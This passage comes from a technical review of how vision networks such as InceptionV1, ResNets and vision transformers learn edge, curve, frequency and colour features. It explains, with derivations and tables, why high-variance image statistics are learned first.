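|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | 90.0% | 58.7% |
| Block 2 | 256 | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| Block 3 | 512 | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Block 4 | 1,024 | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| Block 5 | 2,048 | 78.4% | 92.5% |

Judged by depth, colour is therefore easier to encode than texture, at least in clothing. But the texture scores may rise partly because the number of values per image grows. Baloian and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, so the scores don't show how much of this pattern the network learned.

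### Building a complex Gabor unit

Complex Gabor units, like the complex cells of V1, respond to an edge even if it shifts slightly or its bright and dark sides are swapped. In InceptionV1, they appear in the second layer, where each unit has one weight for each first-layer channel. A complex Gabor unit has large positive weights for several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including pairs with opposite signs.

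An idealised calculation shows why this works. As stripes at the filter's angle slide sideways, a Gabor filter's response before the ReLU follows the cosine of the shift, where one full light-dark cycle is 360 degrees. Its partner gives the negative of that response. A second pair, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the first, responds at the positions where the first pair gives nothing.

| Shift of the stripes | One Gabor | Opposite-sign pair | Two pairs, a quarter-cycle apart |
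|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With four filters, the response never drops below 71% of its maximum. InceptionV1's actual weights are less regular than this, and the pooling between its first two layers adds some tolerance to position.

### Building and testing a curve detector

The third layer's tiny curve detectors respond to small arrangements of edges. A 3 by 3 filter can detect an arch by having positive weights for a rising edge on the left, a horizontal edge in the middle and a falling edge on the right. These units also respond moderately to an incomplete arch, because each edge in the right place adds to the sum.

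Larger curve detectors combine the outputs of smaller ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked at the weights that connect a small curve detector in the fourth layer to a larger one in the fifth. These weights form a 5 by 5 grid, and the positive ones trace the shape of the larger curve, so a small curve excites the larger detector wherever it runs along that curve. Detectors for small curves that bend the opposite way have negative weights at the same points. The pattern of weights rotates with the angle of the curve detector.

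The fifth layer's ten curve detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. They are probably the most thoroughly tested units in any vision network. The Circuits researchers drew artificial curves with different angles and radii, and some of these produced responses 24 standard deviations above a detector's average for photographs. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector's response fell as the next detector's rose.

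The researchers also checked whether the units respond to any shape with an edge at a matching angle. Sharp corners did excite the units when one side lined up with the preferred curve, but the response grew as they rounded the corner.

The results were less clear for photographs. One researcher sorted more than 800 images for a single curve detector without seeing its responses. The images that produced the strongest responses reliably contained curves at the right angle. But the detector responded at 11% of the positions tested, usually weakly, and many of those images had no obvious curve. Weighted by response strength, images with clear or imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Closer inspection showed that some of the rest contained faint curves the researcher had missed. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift a detector's response by several standard deviations.

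In the most demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detectors from scratch. For *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of a small artificial network by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. The hand-built units responded much like the real ones across a range of angles and radii. This is good evidence that the account describes a method that works, and that InceptionV1 uses something close to it. It doesn't rule out that the real detectors have other functions, since Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many of the detectors' smaller weights.

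The ten detectors were supposed to cover every angle, but their coverage had two large gaps and some smaller ones. Units that respond to curves in two very different directions seemed to fill part of these gaps. The extra curve latents that Gorton found with sparse autoencoders fill several of them.

InceptionV1's fourth and fifth layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the curve latents in the fifth layer tend to be concentrated in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. For the most concentrated latent, about 80% of the positive weight was in that branch, although many other latents were spread across several. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) found that colour latents in a deeper layer rely heavily on the branch with 1 by 1 filters. That makes sense, because a unit needs to compare neighbouring positions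 to detect a curve but not to detect a colour.

### High-low frequency detectors

While going through the early layers systematically, researchers found 15 units in the fourth layer that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other. They had expected edge and curve detectors, since both were already known from animal brains, but not these units.

Photographs that excited the units often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But watermark text also excited them, even though it doesn't mark the boundary of an object. In a controlled test, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the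 units covered the full circle.

The weights explain how the units work. Their strongest inputs from the third layer fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures, and all 15 units use the same two groups. For a unit that responds to a fine pattern on the left, the response is roughly

$$r \approx \text{ReLU}\big[(H_{\text{left}} - H_{\text{right}}) + (L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{left}})\big]$$

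where $H$ is the activity of the fine-texture group on one side and $L$ is that of the coarse-texture group. A uniform texture gives zero, however fine or coarse it is, because the two sides cancel.

The researchers checked the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers by combining a few basic patterns, and found the same two groups. When they showed each group patterns of a single frequency, one responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of angle. So although spatial frequency is a simple property, InceptionV1 takes four layers to compare it between two places.

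### Building a boundary detector

High-low frequency detectors mainly help find the boundaries of objects. Boundary detectors appear in the fifth layer and combine several cues, none of which is reliable alone. For example, a striped shirt has many edges that are not boundaries, and a single toy may have several contrasting colours.

One unit that detects vertical boundaries adds up evidence from edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines, and high-low frequency detectors along a vertical strip. If each cue added 1 when present and the bias were −1.5, the unit would activate only when at least two cues were present. In the real unit the weights vary, so a single strong cue may sometimes be enough.

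This unit has positive weights for high-low frequency detectors facing both ways, so it responds to a boundary regardless of which side has the finer pattern. The same mechanism lets a complex Gabor respond to an edge regardless of which side is bright. Of the 20 fifth-layer units with the strongest overall weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Some units also have negative weights for these detectors in places where an object should be unbroken.

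Another boundary unit responded more when one side had fur. Gorton found that a sparse autoencoder split its activity into a latent for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur, both at the same angle. InceptionV1 probably learned so much about fur because ImageNet includes many dog breeds.

### Are the families real?

The Circuits researchers warned that these families were ad hoc groupings defined by people. They suspected that some families were real but thought many others were just convenient labels. They studied some units for months and others for only a few minutes. The fifth layer was especially hard to sort because many of its units no longer match a simple pattern but don't yet match a particular object.

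Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tested whether similar families would emerge automatically. A modified sparse autoencoder learns to predict the fifth layer's activations for each rotated or mirrored copy of an image from the layer's activations for the original alone. Two latents count as similar if rotating or reflecting the pattern of one produces the pattern of the other.

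The latents formed clusters that largely matched the hand-made families when plotted by this similarity. The method also recovered the geometric difference between line latents, which look the same after half a turn, and curve latents, which need a full turn. An ordinary sparse autoencoder produced less distinct clusters.

The result partly supports the catalogue. The similarity measure treats rotated copies as identical, so it was bound to group curve detectors at different angles together. Even with this measure, some of the divisions were gradual. One cluster ranged smoothly from sharp corners to rounded dents, so dividing it into two families would be subjective.

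### Do other networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues described their evidence that the same features recur across networks as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that high-low frequency detectors appeared at nearly the same relative depth in four different networks, between 29% and 33% of the way through. However, people identified the units by eye, and nobody counted how often they looked for a unit and failed to find it.

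In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, each starting from different random weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose responses to the same images correlated most strongly with its own.

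In the first layer, the best-matched filters had correlations close to 1 with their counterparts in the other network, and the worst-matched had correlations of about 0.3. On average, matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Matching by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave similar results, and seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

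A unit in one network may have no counterpart in another even when both networks encode the same feature. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to cover a range of features that another covers with five. Two networks could then both encode every edge angle, yet have few Gabor filters at exactly the same angles. Matching individual units therefore underestimates what the networks have in common. Gorton's missing curves posed the same problem within a single network.

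Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing whole layers. In one method, called stitching, they connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter and test whether the combined network still works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes a study in which Lenc and Vedaldi connected a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on scenes and kept good accuracy. The paper also notes that the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

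Other comparisons have found similar results. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews evidence that the early layers of independently trained vision networks tend to match each other, as do the middle layers and the late layers. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), reports that networks trained with and without labels have very similar intermediate layers but different final ones. These results suggest that the training task affects the final layers more than the ones before them. But they don't show which features the networks share, and the earlier result from Hermann and Lampinen shows that even two untrained networks can match closely.

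*CNN Filter DB* (2022) directly compared the weights of more than 1.4 billion filters from hundreds of trained networks and found little difference between tasks or between kinds of image. The clearest exceptions were GAN discriminators, networks trained to tell real images from generated ones.

In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) studied ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that applies a 7 by 7 filter to each channel separately, then mixes the channels at each position. Older networks combine these two operations. Babaiee and others had earlier grouped millions of per-channel filters from different networks and layers, and found that they resemble a few simple shapes: smooth blobs, and the differences between neighbouring parts of a blob, which act as edge filters.

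A small ConvNeXt built from only eight filter shapes reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy as one with freely trained filters. The eight shapes are one blob, one sharpening filter, two centred edge filters and four finer edge filters that sit slightly off-centre. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced each shape with an idealised version calculated from a formula and built the network from these versions.

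ConvNeXt's edge filters, even the earliest, work on the outputs of previous layers rather than on pixels, so they don't necessarily detect edges in the image. If a channel responds to fur, for example, an edge filter applied to it marks where the fur stops. The same pattern of weights can therefore recur throughout a network but detect completely different features in different layers.

### When clean Gabor filters don't appear

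Gabor filters are common in first layers but do not always appear. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes.

Simple features can also be hard to find in a network trained on full-sized photographs. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 to predict ImageNet labels and found noisy, fine-grained patterns in its first layer. They then trained another ResNet-34 on the same photographs to imitate the predictions of a network trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so emphasises edges. The imitating network learned smooth filters, including Gabor-like and colour-opponent ones.

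The imitating network had smoother filters but classified only 53.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 73.9% for the network with noisy filters. Much of the gap probably comes from its teacher, which was right only 48.43% of the time on its own event-camera images. When Kihara and colleagues mixed the teacher's predictions with the correct labels, accuracy rose to 69.7%, but the filters were on average about as irregular as those of the ordinary network.

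The pictures of the filters may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers scaled each filter to the same range of brightness, which makes faint noise as visible as a strong pattern. Even so, the experiment shows that a network can classify photographs well without a tidy set of Gabor filters. ResNets use batch normalisation, so the lack of modern training techniques can't be the only cause of messy filters like those in InceptionV1's first layer.

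### Vision transformers

Researchers can also display the filters that a vision transformer uses to turn image patches into tokens. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström et al. (2025) compared the filters of DINOv2, which was trained without labels, with those of DeiT III, which was trained on labelled images. The two sets looked qualitatively different, so the training method seems to affect even the first layer. However, they compared the filters by eye and did not measure particular features.

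Transformers and convolutional networks are more alike when compared across all their layers. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled the units of several transformers and a ResNet-50 by the concept each responded to, and counted the kinds of concept in each layer. In both architectures, colours were most common near the start, textures and materials in the middle, and objects towards the end. The ResNet-50 had more units for textures and patterns, while the transformers had more for objects and natural elements in their middle layers. The small receptive fields of early convolutional layers can't explain this order in a transformer, because attention can combine information from the whole image in the first layer.

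## Why do these features arise, and in what order are they learned?

Convolutional networks and vision transformers learn similar simple features despite their different architectures, so part of the explanation is probably what they share. Both usually train on photographs, and both learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Photographs have strong statistical regularities, and networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the strongest ones first.

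### The statistics of photographs

Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface and so have similar colours. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found that the correlation between pixels 10 apart was still above 0.5.

As a result, coarse patterns vary more from one photograph to the next than fine ones do. Suppose the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum measures coarse brightness and their difference measures fine detail. Dividing both by $\sqrt{2}$ puts them on the same scale:

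$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, \qquad \text{Var}\!\left(\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1$$

The coarse pattern has 19 times the variance of the fine one. Principal component analysis (PCA) extends this calculation to whole patches by finding the pattern along which patches vary most, then the pattern that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. The first principal components have low spatial frequencies. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that in natural images the variance of later components falls off as a power law.

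Horizontal and vertical edges are more common than diagonal ones because of horizons, tree trunks and buildings. People notice small changes of angle more easily when lines are near horizontal or vertical, which vision scientists call the oblique effect.

### Sparse coding

In 1996, the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that Gabor-like filters can emerge from the statistics of photographs without any labels. Their method, sparse coding, describes each image patch $x$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$ in amounts $a_i$, and looks for patterns that can do this with few large amounts. One version minimises

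$$\Big\| x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

over a large collection of patches. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second favours using few patterns: one pattern with an amount of 1 costs $\lambda$, while 16 patterns with amounts of 1/4 have the same total of squares but cost $4\lambda$. The method finds the best amounts for some patches, adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. (The sparse autoencoders that Gorton applied to InceptionV1 make the same trade-off, with a layer's activations in place of pixels.)

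The resulting patterns are small, oriented and striped, like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. They suit photographs because most patches are smooth or contain only a few edges. A few of these patterns can describe an edge that would take many waves to describe if each wave covered the whole patch.

Variance alone doesn't give this result. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) applied PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to patches from ImageNet. This produced waves that extend across the patch, because the statistics of photographs are roughly the same at every position. On the same patches, independent component analysis (ICA), a close relative of sparse coding, produced filters much like those in AlexNet's first layer.

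ICA first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. It then searches for filters whose responses differ as much as possible from a bell curve. One measure of this difference is excess kurtosis, which for a response $s$ with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of $s^4$ minus 3. Suppose a filter gives 0 for 90% of patches and $\pm\sqrt{10}$ for the other 10%. Its variance is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and its excess kurtosis is 0.1 × 100 − 3 = 7, compared with 0 for a bell curve. Edge filters behave roughly like this. *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network* (2024) notes that ICA filters respond sparsely to natural images.

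Ricci and colleagues then tracked the excess kurtosis of the first layer in three convolutional networks as they trained on ImageNet. It started near zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and levelled off. Rough Gabor filters appeared in AlexNet during the rise and became sharper over the rest of training. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that training on labels exploits the same statistics as ICA. Edge filters would raise the kurtosis however they arose.

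### Why high-variance features come first

Sparse coding shows which filters suit photographs, but not the order in which a network learns them. To explain the order, Benjamin and colleagues analysed linear networks, which have no ReLU and are simple enough to solve exactly. The simplest has one layer and learns to reproduce its input image.

Principal components are uncorrelated, so we can follow each one separately. Let $s$ be the amount of one component in a patch, with mean 0 and variance $v$, and let $w$ be the network's weight on it. The network outputs $ws$, so half the average squared error is

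$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s - ws)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,(1-w)^2$$

Gradient descent with very small steps changes $w$ at a rate of minus the slope of $L$. Starting from a weight of zero, this gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = v\,(1-w), \qquad w(t) = 1 - e^{-vt}$$

For components with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, the weights grow as follows:

| Variance | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 2$ | $t = 8$ | $t = 32$ |
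|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

A component with a quarter of the variance takes four times as long to reach the same weight. The network could represent all three components perfectly, but if training stops at $t = 0.5$, it mostly reproduces the first. Benjamin and colleagues define sensitivity as the square of the change in output. Squaring makes the gap larger, giving sensitivities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.01 at that point.

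Their paper describes the rate of learning in a slightly confusing way. For a network with $N$ layers, it gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = N\,\lambda\,w^{2(N-1)/N}\,(1-w)$$

and calls $\lambda$ the standard deviation of the component. But it also defines the $\lambda$ values as the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, and those are variances. With $N = 1$, the equation becomes $dw/dt = \lambda(1-w)$, which matches the derivation above if $\lambda = v$. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, likewise derive a rate set by the covariance matrix. The order of learning is the same either way, but the speeds differ. A component with four times the variance grows four times as fast, whereas a rate set by the standard deviation would make it only twice as fast.

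A feature's variance also differs from how common it is. A binary feature present in a fraction $p$ of patches has variance $p(1-p)$. This is close to $p$ for rare features, but a feature present in 99% of patches has a variance of only about 0.01.

### What depth changes

With two layers, the equation becomes $dw/dt = 2vw(1-w)$. Growth now depends on the current weight, so a weight of exactly zero never changes, and a weight near zero grows slowly at first. The curve is S-shaped. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) gives its solution, which for a target weight of 1 and a starting weight of $w_0$ is

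$$w(t) = \frac{A\,e^{2vt}}{1 + A\,e^{2vt}}, \qquad A = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0}$$

The next table shows the weights on all three components at the moment when the one with variance 1 is half learned.

| Variance | One layer, starting at 0 | Two layers, starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Depth therefore makes the network learn the components more nearly one at a time. This depends on small starting weights, and Benjamin and colleagues used weights 100 times smaller than usual. Hacohen and Weinshall analysed very wide linear networks with larger starting weights. Early in training, these networks follow the one-layer curve but learn faster in proportion to the number of layers.

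When Benjamin and colleagues trained linear networks on more than 100,000 greyscale patches from ImageNet, the networks learned the components in order of variance. The finest stripes a network was reliably sensitive to also became finer at a steady rate, and children's visual acuity likewise improves roughly linearly with age. In a foreword to *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin cautions that many learning procedures might lead to similar outcomes, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the brain uses gradient descent.

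### Orientation and hue in trained networks

Practical vision networks are not linear, so Benjamin and colleagues checked whether three networks trained on ImageNet were also more sensitive to common features. They showed Gabor patterns to VGG16 (a 16-layer relative of VGG-19), ResNet18 and a vision transformer, and measured how much each layer's activity changed when the angle $\theta$ changed slightly:

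$$D(\theta) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th activation in the layer. All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical orientations, as people are, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. The pattern was absent in the same architectures with random weights, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer.

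They then retrained some of the networks on ImageNet photographs rotated by 45 degrees, leaving out the transformer because it would have taken too much compute. Sensitivity rose at the diagonals and fell at horizontal and vertical, as expected if the photographs cause the pattern. But some of the extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical remained.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the remainder to architecture. Some networks, including AlexNet, pool over overlapping blocks on a square grid, which makes them more sensitive to horizontal and vertical orientations. It is unclear how to reconcile this explanation with the untrained networks, which showed no such preference.

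Hue makes a cleaner test, since a square grid shouldn't favour one hue over another. The researchers tested ResNet18 on images that were each a single colour and found that its sensitivity to changes in hue followed how often each hue occurs in ImageNet. When they retrained it on photographs with every hue shifted 90 degrees around the colour wheel, its sensitivity shifted to match. This is good evidence that the training images cause the pattern, but the published results cover only one network per condition, so they can't show how much the pattern varies between training runs.

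Neuroscientists usually explain such patterns with the theory of efficient coding. A brain has a limited number of neurons and its signals are noisy, so it does best to devote more of its resources to common features. This theory fits these networks less well, because their responses had no noise during testing and their inner layers had more units than the image had pixels. Gradual learning can produce the same pattern without such limits.

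### How labels and long training change the order

A network that reproduces images has no labels to predict. When a linear network predicts a label instead, what matters is also how the component varies with the label. If their covariance is $c$, the one-layer equation and its solution become

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c - vw, \qquad w(t) = \frac{c}{v}\left(1 - e^{-vt}\right)$$

If $c = 0$, the weight never grows, however large the variance. If two components have the same correlation with the label, the network finishes learning the one with the higher variance first.

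In photographs, common features might also be more useful. Benjamin and colleagues separated the two explanations by training a three-layer ReLU network to sort striped patterns into 60 ranges of angle. When every angle was equally common but some had noisier labels, the network became more sensitive to the angles with reliable labels. The researchers then made some angles more common and added just enough label noise to them that every angle carried the same total information. The network was still more sensitive to the common angles.

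Chowers and Weiss found stronger evidence that labels matter little in the first layer. They measured how strongly a network's first-layer filters respond to each principal component of small image patches, from coarse to fine. For a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the profiles of these responses had a correlation of 0.99 between runs with different starting weights. When they trained the network on random labels, so that it could only memorise the images, its profile still had a correlation of 0.90 with that of a network trained on the true labels.

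The profile isn't essential for good performance either. Deep networks whose first layer stayed fixed at random values classified CIFAR-10 about as well as fully trained ones, apparently because their later layers learned to compensate. These results don't show that networks trained on random labels learn Gabor filters, because filters with different shapes can have the same profile.

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a linear convolutional network trained on labels unrelated to any single component. In a finite set of images, every component still has some chance covariance with the labels, and its size is proportional to $\sqrt{v}$. Substituting this for $c$ gives weights proportional to $(1 - e^{-vt})/\sqrt{v}$, which is the continuous version of their formula. Leaving out the constant, the weights on the three components from before are:

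| Variance | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 2$ | Unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (coarse) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (medium) | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 (fine) | 0.24 | 0.79 | 2.00 |

The coarse component has the largest weight at first, then the medium one, and after unlimited training the fine one. The final weights exactly cancel the differences in variance, so every component contributes equally to the output, which is called whitening. Trained networks stop before they reach full whitening. Their first layers respond most to intermediate spatial frequencies and reduce the correlation between positions 10 pixels apart from above 0.5 to around 0.2. The formula's profile had a correlation of 0.90 with those of ImageNet networks, but the researchers chose the training time $t$ that fitted best, which makes the agreement somewhat easier to achieve.

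A claim that networks favour high-variance features is therefore incomplete without the length of training. In the reconstruction network, every weight eventually reaches 1 and the preference disappears. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, raise this as a limitation of the explanation and argue that a lasting preference needs some constraint on the network, such as a narrow layer. Their objection applies to the reconstruction model, but the ImageNet networks still had uneven sensitivity after ordinary training, which was 90 passes through the images for the retrained ones.

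Labels can also override the image statistics if they are closely tied to a simple feature. Chowers and Weiss divided the CIFAR-10 images into ten new classes by how strongly each image contained one component. Training on these classes produced a first-layer profile that had almost no correlation with the profile from random labels.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a theory that combines both influences. They derive a simplified version of gradient descent for networks with very small starting weights. At each layer, it looks for features $\varphi$ that maximise

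$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\varphi(x)^2\,\big]\Big|$$

where $y$ is the label, measured from its average. A limit on the size of $\varphi$ favours features that are simple to compute from the previous layer.

The square matters for edges because opposite edges give an edge filter responses of opposite sign before the ReLU, so the filter's average response may be about the same for animals and vehicles. If vehicles have stronger vertical edges, though, the squared response of a vertical-edge filter will be higher for them. Edges can therefore be useful even when, as Chowers and Weiss found, no single component correlates much with the label. Applied to pixels, the procedure of Dandi and colleagues first finds a direction sensitive to colour, then local contrast and edge-like filters. It also matched or beat early gradient descent at telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 when training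 data was scarce. The procedure describes the start of training better than the end.

### Spectral bias is not about spatial frequency

Researchers often say that neural networks learn low frequencies first, a tendency that Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Frequency here means how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes, not the spatial frequency of a pattern in an image.

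*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to output $\sin(x) + \sin(2x)$ from a single number $x$. The network first learns something close to $\sin(x)$ and adds the faster wave later.

For images, one kind of frequency can be high while the other is low. A network that measures the overall strength of very fine stripes computes a low-frequency function of a high spatial frequency, because its output changes smoothly as the stripes get stronger. Another network might output whether the average brightness, rounded to a whole number, is odd or even. It uses only the coarsest property of the image, but the function has a high frequency because small changes in brightness flip its output.

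Xu and colleagues tested for spectral bias on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They replaced each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of similar images to get the smooth part of the target function. The remainder was the rapidly changing part. In every network they tried, including a VGG16, the error on the smooth part fell much faster. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) also found spectral bias in ImageNet classifiers, which learned higher-frequency functions for classes with more varied images.

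Separate experiments support the claim that networks learn coarse image patterns first. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) treats the two claims as different lines of research and notes that both report a progression from low to high. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 small VGG-style networks to recognise five kinds of small mammal, then tested them on images that kept only the first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. Accuracy on images with 1 or 10 components peaked after a few passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy on images with 100 or 1,000 kept rising. The networks therefore relied on the highest-variance patterns early in training and learned to use finer ones later.

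Hacohen and Weinshall also showed that the two effects are separable. Different networks tend to learn individual images in the same order, including linear networks, which are too simple for spectral bias to explain the similarity. When the researchers whitened the images, which removes all differences in variance, nonlinear networks still learned them in similar orders, but the similarity was weaker. They suggest that image variance dominates early in training and other factors gradually take over.

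### Do early layers settle first?

Simple features mostly appear in early layers, so a network would learn them sooner if its early layers finished training first. Chen et al. (2023) report in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?* that early layers do finish first. They attribute this to the error changing more gently around the best weights for early layers, which makes the gradient steadier and allows faster progress. They also found that early layers tend to learn the low-frequency part of the target function and deeper layers the high-frequency part. Frequency here describes how quickly the function's output changes, so this finding doesn't show that early layers learn coarse image patterns.

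Many other studies have found that networks settle from the first layer upwards, but researchers disagree about what this means. As *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out, an early layer may stop changing because it has reached its best state, or because the gradient that reaches it has become too small to change it. Early layers also tend to stay closer to their random starting weights. The frozen networks of Chowers and Weiss add to the doubt, because if later layers can compensate for a random first layer, the first layer may stop changing well before it reaches its best state. Early settling therefore shows that a feature appeared early, but the network may not have finished refining it.

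### A network that learns from variance alone

If variance largely determines what networks learn first, a network that learned only from variance should still develop useful features. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built such a network with 11 layers. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters to every channel, eight for edges at different angles and one for coarse brightness. It then combines the results at each position, using weights found by PCA on the layer's own activations. They trained the network one layer at a time, without labels or gradient descent.

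After training on only 10,000 images, the early layers responded to edges, orientations and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects. The researchers then tested whether people could recognise what channels in the last layer responded to. Participants saw 24 images that either all strongly activated a channel or all weakly activated it, and chose which of two other groups of images matched.

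| Network | Correct matches (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| PCA in every layer, 10,000 images | 87% |
| Random weights | 68% |
| PCA in the last layer only | 60% |
| Trained with labels on about a million images | 96% |

PCA in the last layer alone didn't help, so the recognisable features depend on applying it at every step.

The early layers were also a good starting point for learning with labels. When Passi and colleagues trained the first five layers with PCA, froze them, and trained the rest to classify objects, accuracy fell only slightly. Freezing five random layers caused a large drop. A network can apparently work around one random layer much more easily than five. PCA also helped predict the brain activity of people looking at photographs. With 1,000 training images, a network trained with PCA and then labels predicted activity in the higher visual areas better than one trained with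 labels alone. This advantage disappeared with 10,000 images.

Participants also recognised features faster for channels with higher variance. The correlation between a channel's variance rank and its average reaction time was modest, at 0.37, and it concerns the complex features of the last layer rather than edges or colours.

The experiment can't show that variance produces edge filters, because the researchers built those filters in. They cite earlier work suggesting that variance might produce them if each patch fades out towards its borders before PCA. Groups of components can then together reproduce Gabor-like filters. Without the fading, nothing distinguishes the centre of the patch from the rest, so PCA produces waves across the whole patch.

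## How do networks encode colour, and does it resemble human colour vision?

Colour is easy to encode by at least two of the measures so far. A probe can read it from an untrained network, and trained networks usually have colour-contrast units in their first layer. These units set one colour against another, as human colour vision does. A network trained to recognise objects can also divide hues into categories much as people do. Networks seem to match people less well on small differences between similar colours, though the evidence on that is harder to interpret.

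### How many units are selective for colour?

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) scored the units of VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that excited it most, giving more weight to patches that produced stronger responses. The average has a red blob in the middle if all the patches do, but turns greyish if their colours differ.

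Their colour selectivity index measures how far the average image departs from shades of grey. It treats each pixel as a point in a space with one axis for intensity and two for opponent colours. A weighted form of PCA finds the direction $v$ along which the pixels vary most, and the index is the angle between $v$ and the intensity axis $b$, as a fraction of a right angle:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\!\left(\frac{b\cdot v}{\|b\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

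An average image that varies only in brightness scores 0. One that varies equally in brightness and between red and green has an angle of 45 degrees and scores 0.5. One that varies only in colour scores 1.

By this index, about 40% of the units in the first layer were selective for colour, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. The number of colour-selective units still rises, from about 38 to 77 to 100 per layer, because the layers grow from 96 units to 256 and then 512.

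The index can miss units that encode colour without preferring a particular one. A unit that responds to any vivid colour would have a greyish average and a low score. InceptionV1's black-and-white detectors would too, although nearly all their large input weights come from colour units.

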